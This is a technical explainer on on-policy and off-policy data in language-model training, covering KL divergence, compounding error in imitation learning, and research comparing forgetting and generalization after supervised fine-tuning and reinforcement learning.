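# On-policy and off-policy data in alignment methods

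## What it means for data to be on-policy or off-policy

On-policy and off-policy are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Data is on-policy if the system learning from it also produced it, in its current state. Data from any other source is off-policy. The distinction now matters well outside reinforcement learning, because nearly every method for training or monitoring a language model needs text. A chatbot's developers, for instance, can pay people to write example answers, collect answers from a stronger chatbot, or have their own chatbot write them. The resulting models can differ even when all the answers are correct.

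### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each state of the world. A language model fits this description closely, since it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for everything in its vocabulary. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

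A model's outputs become its inputs, so the states a policy reaches depend on the policy itself. A language model that writes a false step in a proof has to continue from that step, just as a learner driver who drifts toward the ditch has to steer from a position the instructor was never in.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the target policy, which the algorithm tries to improve, from the behavior policy, which collected the data. On-policy methods use the same policy for both. In off-policy methods, the data may come from earlier trials, from parallel workers running the policy with different parameters, or from human demonstrators. They can learn from many sources and so need fewer fresh samples, but they are more complicated. Many reweight the data by an importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the target policy divided by its probability under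 the behavior policy.

For a language model, on-policy data is text sampled from the current model under the conditions in which developers will train, monitor or use it. All other text is off-policy.

### Author, version and prompt

"Off-policy" covers all data that isn't on-policy, so the term alone doesn't specify which model wrote the text, which version of that model was used, or what prompt it was given.

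Authorship gets the most attention. Text written by a person or a different model is off-model, and it may differ from the current model's text in vocabulary, layout, reasoning habits and mistakes.

Differences between versions of a model are easier to overlook, since the model's name stays the same while its parameters change. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes its preference data as on-policy, although the responses came from development checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) and not from the exact model later trained on them. Data can also become off-policy during training. For *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines sampled responses from the model Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. The data was fully on-policy at the start, but every practical learning rate made the model worse at following instructions.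 The company suggests that any finite batch of samples differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model slightly, and from then on it is training on text from an older version of itself.

Text can be off-policy even for the same version of the model that wrote it, if the prompt used to generate it differs from the one used in training. Suppose a developer instructs a model to talk like a pirate, collects its answers, and trains the same model on them under its ordinary prompt instead. An answer that opens with "Arr, matey" may have been the most likely one under the pirate instruction, but the model would almost never produce it under the ordinary prompt. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, which reports a fine-tuning experiment with such data, calls it "technically off-policy, but not off-model".

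Definitions of on-policy data vary. Paper Notes' summary page *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* lists "on-policy prompted" as one kind of training data in a study of monitoring tools. That label classifies text by which model wrote it. Under the stricter definition, text that a model writes under a special instruction is off-policy for anyone who will monitor the model without that instruction.

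### Offline and online

The related terms "offline" and "online" describe when data is collected. Offline training uses a dataset completed before training began, while online training draws and scores new samples during the run. Off-policy training can also be online, although people often treat "offline" and "off-policy" as synonyms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, points out that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data as they learn. *The Least Restriction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how these algorithms store recent experience in a buffer, learn from the whole buffer, and discard the oldest entries. Such training is online even though some of its data is off-policy.

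Offline training can also start with on-policy data. If a developer samples ten thousand answers from a model and then fine-tunes that model on them, the training is offline, but the data is on-policy at the first update and slightly less so at each later one.

A fixed dataset also has no record of the reward for an action that nobody took when the data was collected, which is a limitation if the policy comes to prefer that action. An online learner can try the action and observe the reward.

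### Where text enters each method

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in a set of example responses, given the tokens before it. People wrote many of these examples for the first chatbots, but other models now usually write them. In the course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, the researcher Nathan Lambert judges that model-written data "has largely won" at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo family, describes a fine-tuning set of about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of two reasoning models. Roughly a third are mathematics problems from one public collection, with the reasoning written by a different model, QwQ-32B.

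In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own responses. A grader scores them, for instance by checking the final answer to a math problem, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The responses come from the current model, or from a version a few updates old if sampling and training run in parallel.

A *reward model* is a grader trained on preference judgments. Developers show a person or another model two responses to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and train the reward model to give that response the higher score. These pairs come from whatever models were available. The reward model later scores responses from the model undergoing RL, which changes as it learns.

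*Preference pairs* can also train a model directly, without a separate reward model, through direct preference optimization (DPO). The model being trained may have written both responses in a pair, or neither. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data for which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The Olmo pipeline thus starts with SFT and DPO, largely on text by other models, and then moves to RL on text by the model itself.

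A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, and uses them to estimate something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive. To build one, a developer runs labeled text through the model, records the activations and fits the classifier to them, without training the model itself. The procedure can use text written by the model or by anyone else, because the model computes activations for any text it processes. In use, though, the probe will mostly be applied to activations computed while the model is generating its own text.

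### Measuring the distance between two policies

Text can be off-policy to different degrees, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat because it uses natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

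Take a teacher model that answers some question in one of two ways, A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and a student that answers A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. Then:

- KL(teacher‖student) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats
- KL(student‖teacher) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

If the student's probability of B falls to 0.001, the teacher-first divergence, or forward KL, jumps to 2.76, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The student-first divergence, or reverse KL, barely changes, reaching 0.69, and in this example it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for omitting answers the teacher would give, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for giving answers the teacher would not. A student that cannot match the teacher fully will therefore spread its probability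 over all the teacher's answers under forward KL, and tend to concentrate it on a few of them under reverse KL.

The direction of the KL divergence determines whose text is used, because the average is over samples from the first distribution. Estimating forward KL takes text from the teacher, and estimating reverse KL takes text from the student. Lambert shows that the standard SFT loss on a teacher's text equals the teacher's entropy (its randomness, which the student cannot change) plus the forward KL from teacher to student. Fine-tuning on text from any source thus amounts to minimizing forward KL from that source to the student. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher grades each token, commonly minimizes reverse KL instead.

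### Compounding error

The classic concern about off-policy data comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. SFT on a teacher's responses is behavior cloning with tokens as actions.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty under this method can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε per step, measured on states the expert visits. The chance of at least one departure during the task is at most εT. After a departure, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covered. Its training doesn't limit its error rate there, so in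 the worst case it incurs the full penalty at every remaining step, up to T in total. Multiplying these two bounds gives an extra penalty of at most εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. An imitator that is right 99.9% of the time on the expert's states could therefore incur a tenth of the maximum possible loss.

It is an upper bound, but mistakes can in fact compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that is close to text generation. A predictor learns to guess each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it must use its own previous guess. At the same values of ε and T, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at 0.001.

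DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, starts like behavior cloning, with a learner imitating expert demonstrations. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reached, including the bad ones, with the action the expert would have taken there. Those labeled states join the dataset, a new learner trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

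If a learner errs with probability ε on the states it reaches by its own actions, the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

That comparison assumes that mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action ruins the task beyond the expert's ability to repair it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². The comparison also depends on how the two values of ε relate, since one measures error on the expert's states and the other measures error on the learner's own. Being right 99.9% of the time may well be harder in the messy situations a learner creates for itself than in the states the expert visits.

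Language-model researchers have adopted the argument almost unchanged. Thinking Machines compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) presents on-policy distillation as a way to address the mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the histories a model encounters in deployment. Lambert more cautiously calls the quadratic bound "more of an analogy" for language models. The theorem counts disagreements between two choices of action, whereas a language model's loss compares whole probability distributions over the next token.

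### The case for plain imitation

A stronger objection comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which proved that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses log loss, the loss language models already use. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Its sum over a response is the negative log probability of the entire response, so minimizing it fits the distribution of whole responses and not just of single steps.

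The older analysis bounds the error rate per step, then multiplies by T to bound the chance of any error. Foster and colleagues use log loss to bound that chance directly. They also remove the penalty for moving from the expert's states to the learner's. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one chooses the actions.

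If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among, and R is the largest total reward a single attempt can earn. The bound does not explicitly depend on T, the number of steps. If a response earns a single pass or fail, R is 1, and the guarantee is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, provided |Π| does not grow with length. If every step earns up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. Earlier work had reached this linear rate only by having the expert correct the learner.

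This does not contradict the εT² bound, which takes the per-step error rate as given and describes the worst case. The newer result starts from the number of demonstrations. It requires that the learner be able to represent the expert exactly and that it share parameters across steps, as the transformers behind current language models do. The simple formula also assumes a fixed expert, whereas a teacher language model samples its answers at random. With random experts, the pass-or-fail guarantee still does not depend on length, but the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Where rewards build up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed may again have to grow with T². Correcting the learner on its own states would not remove that requirement in general, since the proof also covers online learners.

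Online correction can still outperform offline learning in some cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. DAgger needs only a handful of episodes because it can learn the repair without learning the first action, while an offline learner has to imitate the first action.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert. In the one language-like task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, the gap widened with length. They attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complex for longer strings and was therefore harder to learn.

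The assumption that the learner can represent the expert often fails in practice, for instance when a small student imitates a large teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues later proved that errors then grow with length again. The learned model can be worse than the best model available to it by a factor that rises with the number of tokens. On-policy data does not fully solve this, because their lower bound covers every training objective that adds up losses token by token, including those of online imitation learning.

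The expert may also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher whose action is replaced by noise with a fixed probability at each step, and a student meant to do as well as the teacher would without the noise. At a noise rate of 5%, fewer than one in a hundred demonstrations of 100 steps is free of errors. Once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with T if the student learns only from recordings, but only polynomially if it can ask the same noisy teacher about the states it reaches itself. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on grade-school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampled at a very high temperature, which makes its word choices erratic. Students that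 learned on their own text did substantially better than those that learned only from recordings when the teachers were noisy, and about as well when the teachers were clean.

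## Forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning

Training a model on one task also changes how it behaves on others. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, for example, may get worse at writing code. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training. In 2025 two groups independently reported that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, and both attributed the difference to on-policy data. Later experiments support part of that explanation but also show that much of the gap depends on training settings.

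### The trade-off between new and old abilities

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the small open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For the mathematics SFT data, they sampled up to 16 answers per problem from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct result. The chemistry answers came from GPT-4o in the same way, so both datasets were off-model. The RL runs used the same prompts and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. In a fourth experiment, the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B learned to pick up a can in simulation,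 and the researchers tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates (the size of each update), batch sizes and schedules. Comparing single runs of each method could mislead, because a run with tiny updates learns little and forgets little. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average on six older benchmarks, and traced the best combinations each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, the older scores stayed almost flat with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost them quickly at high accuracy. SFT runs on chemistry with 7B and 14B models showed the same trade-off.

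The group then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. This takes hundreds of runs, so they set up a toy experiment with a three-layer network, which they first trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A digit answer was correct if it had the right parity, so any even digit was correct for an image of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and tested it on clothing. RL rewarded every digit of the right parity, while one of the SFT datasets labeled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1.

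Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(original‖fine-tuned), measured on the digit images, and found that SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The opposite direction of KL did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93, while changes in the network's weights or activations reached at most 0.58. The fit was weaker in the language-model experiments, at 0.71. They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law. It would be useful in practice because a developer could measure the divergence on the new task without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

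If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should forget little when its data keeps the model close. To test this, the researchers took the original network's probabilities for each digit image, removed the digits of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest and drew labels from the result. SFT on this "oracle" data forgot less than RL did, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this toy setting, the network's final distribution mattered more than the training algorithm, but the researchers did not build an oracle for language models.

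RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller KL. It trains on the model's own answers, and it also pushes down the wrong ones. To separate the two, the group compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and trains only on the correct samples. SimPO trains on fixed pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT, so the difference between GRPO and SFT came from the source of the answers rather than the use of negative examples.

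1–0 Reinforce is also SFT on continually refreshed data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same method by simplifying GRPO. It removes the KL penalty and reward normalization and rewards only answers that are both correct and short, which leaves SFT on the model's own filtered answers. This cut one model's average response from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 without losing accuracy. The names "SFT" and "RL" therefore don't reliably indicate whether a method uses on-policy data.

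### Why reweighting keeps a model close

Suppose a base model gives correct answer A to some question 60% of the time, a different correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 30%. If training keeps the model's own correct answers and discards the rest, A rises to 6/7, or about 86%, and B to 1/7, or about 14%. If the model instead trains on a teacher's dataset that contains only B, it ends up answering B every time. Both new policies are always right, but they lie at different distances from the base model:

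- KL(reweighted‖base) = 0.857 × ln(0.857/0.6) + 0.143 × ln(0.143/0.1) ≈ 0.36 nats
- KL(only B‖base) = 1 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats

Of all policies that give only correct answers, the reweighted policy is the closest to the base model. For any such policy q, KL(q‖base) equals KL(q‖reweighted) − ln 0.7, where 0.7 is the base model's accuracy, and KL(q‖reweighted) reaches its minimum of zero only when q is the reweighted policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward, which repeats this reweighting step by step, converges to the closest fully accurate policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the policies form a mathematically convenient family, which neural networks generally do not, so the theorem describes a tendency of real training but does not guarantee the outcome.

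These distances are KL(new‖base), whereas the measured forgetting law uses KL(base‖new). In the example, KL(base‖new) is infinite for both policies, because each gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base model gives 30% of the time. If both policies gave 1% probability to wrong answers, and the second also gave 1% to A, the values would be 0.78 and 3.25 nats. The two policies rank in the same order under both measures here, but the theorem does not establish this in general.

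By the same formula, a base model with 1% accuracy is at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats from any fully accurate policy, so it cannot become fully accurate and stay close to where it started. If the model never samples a correct answer, RL has no correct samples to reweight, but SFT can still train it on a teacher's answer.

### How fresh the data has to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They then tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and filtered all the data for correctness. They also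 ran REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, for comparison. The table shows the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
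| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

GRPO weights each answer by its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. REINFORCE does not, and it usually learned less than GRPO but still forgot little, so the advantage does not explain why GRPO preserves old abilities. In some cases, such as Qwen on IFEval, REINFORCE may have forgotten little partly because it learned little. GRPO also normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but removing the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. This left on-policy data as the main explanation for the low forgetting.

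On-policy data can vary in how recently the model generated it. In a method called Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (full passes through the data). Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. In Iterative-SFT, they drew new samples from the current model at the start of each epoch. In tests on two Qwen models, this matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch was therefore nearly enough to prevent forgetting, and it takes much less computation than sampling at every step.

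The failure of Self-SFT is hard to explain with the reweighting argument. A model's own correct answers are samples from the fully accurate policy closest to it, so they should be nearly ideal training data, as the oracle labels were in the toy experiment. But the trained model did not end up at that policy. Chen and colleagues estimate that the 1B Llama's KL from its starting point was 39.3 after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. One likely reason, as in Thinking Machines' experiment with Qwen3-32B, is that repeated updates on a finite set of samples fit the model to those particular responses rather than to the distribution they came from.

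### Two modes

The result seems odd at first because of RL's link to reverse KL. Reverse KL favors a few answers over broad coverage, so RL might be expected to forget more than SFT, which minimizes forward KL. Chen and colleagues addressed this with a simulation in which a bell curve centered around −3 represents old knowledge and another around 3.5 represents the new task. They measured how much the trained policy overlapped each curve and stopped training once its overlap with the new one had risen by 0.9.

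When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL forgot less than reverse KL, as expected, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve compared with 0.70. Chen and colleagues then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old knowledge and one at 0.5, partway to the new task. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap because it moved probability from the first curve to the second. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact. The researchers argue that language models resemble the two-curve case because these models already have many distinct modes of response.

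*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) provides theorems that support this picture. If the old and new modes are far apart, reverse KL exerts only an exponentially small pressure on an old mode that is already correct. The policy's starting distance from its target also matters. When Chen and colleagues started the policy's second curve 4 to 6 units from its target, instead of 3, RL began to forget too.

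### The learning rate

In the two-mode simulation, training with forward KL at a lower learning rate avoided forgetting but also failed to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff in language models, where Self-SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran four of Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments with smaller learning rates and smaller batches, and found settings that limit forgetting while still learning the new task. Smaller batches give the model more update steps in the same number of epochs, which partly makes up for the smaller size of each step.

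| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The first row was the worst case of SFT forgetting in the earlier paper. Cutting the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 128 to 16 eliminated the forgetting, although the text was as off-policy as before. Joshi and colleagues took the "original" learning rates from the released training script. The earlier paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its larger models without separating SFT from RL, so there is some doubt about which rates its experiments used. RL still retained more than SFT on the 1B model.

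This result is strong evidence against the claim that off-policy data must cause forgetting. It is harder to reconcile with the frontiers in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 16 to 128. Joshi and colleagues' best SFT setting for a 7B Qwen model on chemistry lies inside that range. With that setting, the model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on older tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported substantial losses at high accuracy for a model of the same size. The two groups may have used different training answers, and they used somewhat different benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and could not find out why.

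On-policy training still seems to make forgetting easier to avoid. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own text under guidance from a copy that has seen the expert's answer. Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates before old abilities collapsed. On questions from the US bar exam, it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on old abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 and SFT gained 7.3.

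A developer who uses SFT therefore has to test the model's old abilities while choosing the training settings. Accuracy on the new task is not enough, because settings with almost equal accuracy can differ greatly in forgetting. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training loss and in the size of the weight changes, and found none. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had also found that smaller learning rates greatly reduce the damage, but they did not show that these always remove it. None of the remedies they tried eliminated the trade-off.

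Some of the forgetting measured by these benchmarks may be a failure to produce answers in a usable form rather than a loss of knowledge. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues' models lost 20 to 49 points on tests that require a free-form response, such as code or mathematics, but only 3 to 8 points on tests that mostly compare fixed answer options. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 8B's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, though the model may still have known the answers to the chat questions.

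### Does KL predict forgetting?

The forgetting law held best in the toy experiment, with one small network and one new task. Chen and colleagues checked it on two language models, three tasks and three training methods, and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. A linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, as the law predicts, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL often forgot less. The 1B Llama had a higher KL after SFT on MMLU than after Self-SFT (48.4 against 39.3), but forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6). KL values from different tasks were even harder to compare. The 1.5B Qwen model lost 3.0 points after Self-SFT on IFEval, with a KL of 25.0, and 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of 3.0.

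*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results on two datasets of new knowledge. Larger KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on the other. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so even the signs are uncertain.

Two further counterexamples use measures of distance other than KL. In the first, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) deliberately damaged a 0.6B Qwen model with aggressive SFT on grade-school mathematics, then used it as the teacher for a student trained on text the student generated itself. Teacher and student drifted equally far from the base model, at 0.0109 on Nie's scale, but the teacher kept 83% of its scores on two older benchmarks while the student kept 95% and also beat the teacher at mathematics. Nie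 measured drift by comparing word-level features of sampled text, so the result shows that this measure fails to predict forgetting but does not test the KL law.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured KL and found that an RL model had moved farther from the base model than an SFT model had, but retained more of its earlier abilities. They suggest that preserving internal circuits matters more than keeping outputs similar. The RL model still used about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the base model used for chemistry questions, while the SFT model used about 52%. But this was a different test from that of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they started the RL run from the SFT model and measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also tested only a single 3B model.

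There is also a theoretical reason to expect exceptions: KL on the new task's prompts measures how the model's behavior changed on those prompts, but forgetting happens on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an old task by the KL measured on that task, and notes that limiting KL on the new task's prompts prevents forgetting only if the two tasks' data are close enough. Computing the bound requires old-task data, which the forgetting law was meant to make unnecessary. Overall, the evidence supports KL as a rough indicator of forgetting when a developer compares runs on the same model and task, but it does not support a single curve that holds across tasks.

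### Which tokens do the damage

An average over whole responses can also hide large differences between tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens in SFT data with those that models generate themselves. A token in a model's own text usually either had a high probability or was chosen when the probability was spread over many tokens. SFT data also contains what the paper calls confident conflicts, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one token but the training example has another. The paper's example is a model that would write "ball" but is trained to write "truncated icosahedron."

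Diao and colleagues attribute the harm to large gradients, the signals that determine how training changes the weights. At the output layer, the gradient is only modestly larger when the model strongly favors another token than when it is uncertain. If the training token has a probability of 1%, the gradient there has a length of about 1.4 when a single rival token holds the other 99%, and about 1.0 when a hundred tokens share the probability equally. The two cases differ more in how much the training token's score, before conversion to a probability, must rise. It must rise by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 relative to the single rival's score to draw level, whereas almost any increase puts it ahead when a hundred tokens are equally likely.

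As a test, the researchers ignored the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability). Forgetting nearly disappeared, but the model also learned the new task less well. Their final method instead weights each token's loss by the entropy, so the model learns most where it is uncertain. On a 4B Qwen model trained on mathematics, general benchmark scores fell by 4.6 points with ordinary SFT and 1.0 with the new method, while mathematics scores were almost the same. On a 9B GLM model, the drops were 6.0 and 3.9 points. Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced forgetting on the 4B model but slightly increased it on the 9B model and on a 32B one, further evidence that limiting the overall KL is not a reliable remedy.

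Another option is to rewrite the training answers. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start from an expert's answer and repeatedly propose changes that preserve its content. They accept or reject each change by a rule that favors text that is likely under the base model. In theory, the distribution of the rewritten answers converges to the base model's distribution restricted to answers equivalent to the expert's, which is the reweighted policy from the example above. The procedure is meant for problems the base model could rarely solve, where filtering its own samples would find nothing. SFT on the rewritten answers often caused less forgetting than on-policy methods did, including on chemistry questions. This agrees with the oracle experiment and extends to language models its finding that data from another source can be safe to train on if it is close enough to what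 the model would produce.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Researchers also disagree about how much each method improves a model on tasks outside its training data. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a common summary of the difference between the methods. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that such comparisons gave SFT too little data. For example, an RL run may sample eight answers to every prompt, while the matching SFT dataset contains one.

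The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks of general reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem scored lower than RL, though answers from the RL-trained model worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. Using as many correct answers as the RL run had produced, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. When the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number of RL samples, SFT generalized as well as RL. SFT on a dataset of the same size, with 90% of its text from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

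Incorrect answers may help because many of their intermediate steps are sound. Hou and colleagues also found that larger datasets include more of the rarer solution methods, and that these methods solve more of the general reasoning questions as the dataset grows. Their result refutes the idea that SFT can only memorize. But the best dataset came mostly from a model already trained with RL, so the result does not make RL unnecessary.

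RL does not always generalize either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The researchers attribute this to the problem-solving strategies that training strengthens, such as algebra or exhaustive search. In their mathematical model, RL strengthens every strategy that earns a reward in training, roughly in proportion to how often the base model used it, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. Either method can suppress a strategy that another task needs.

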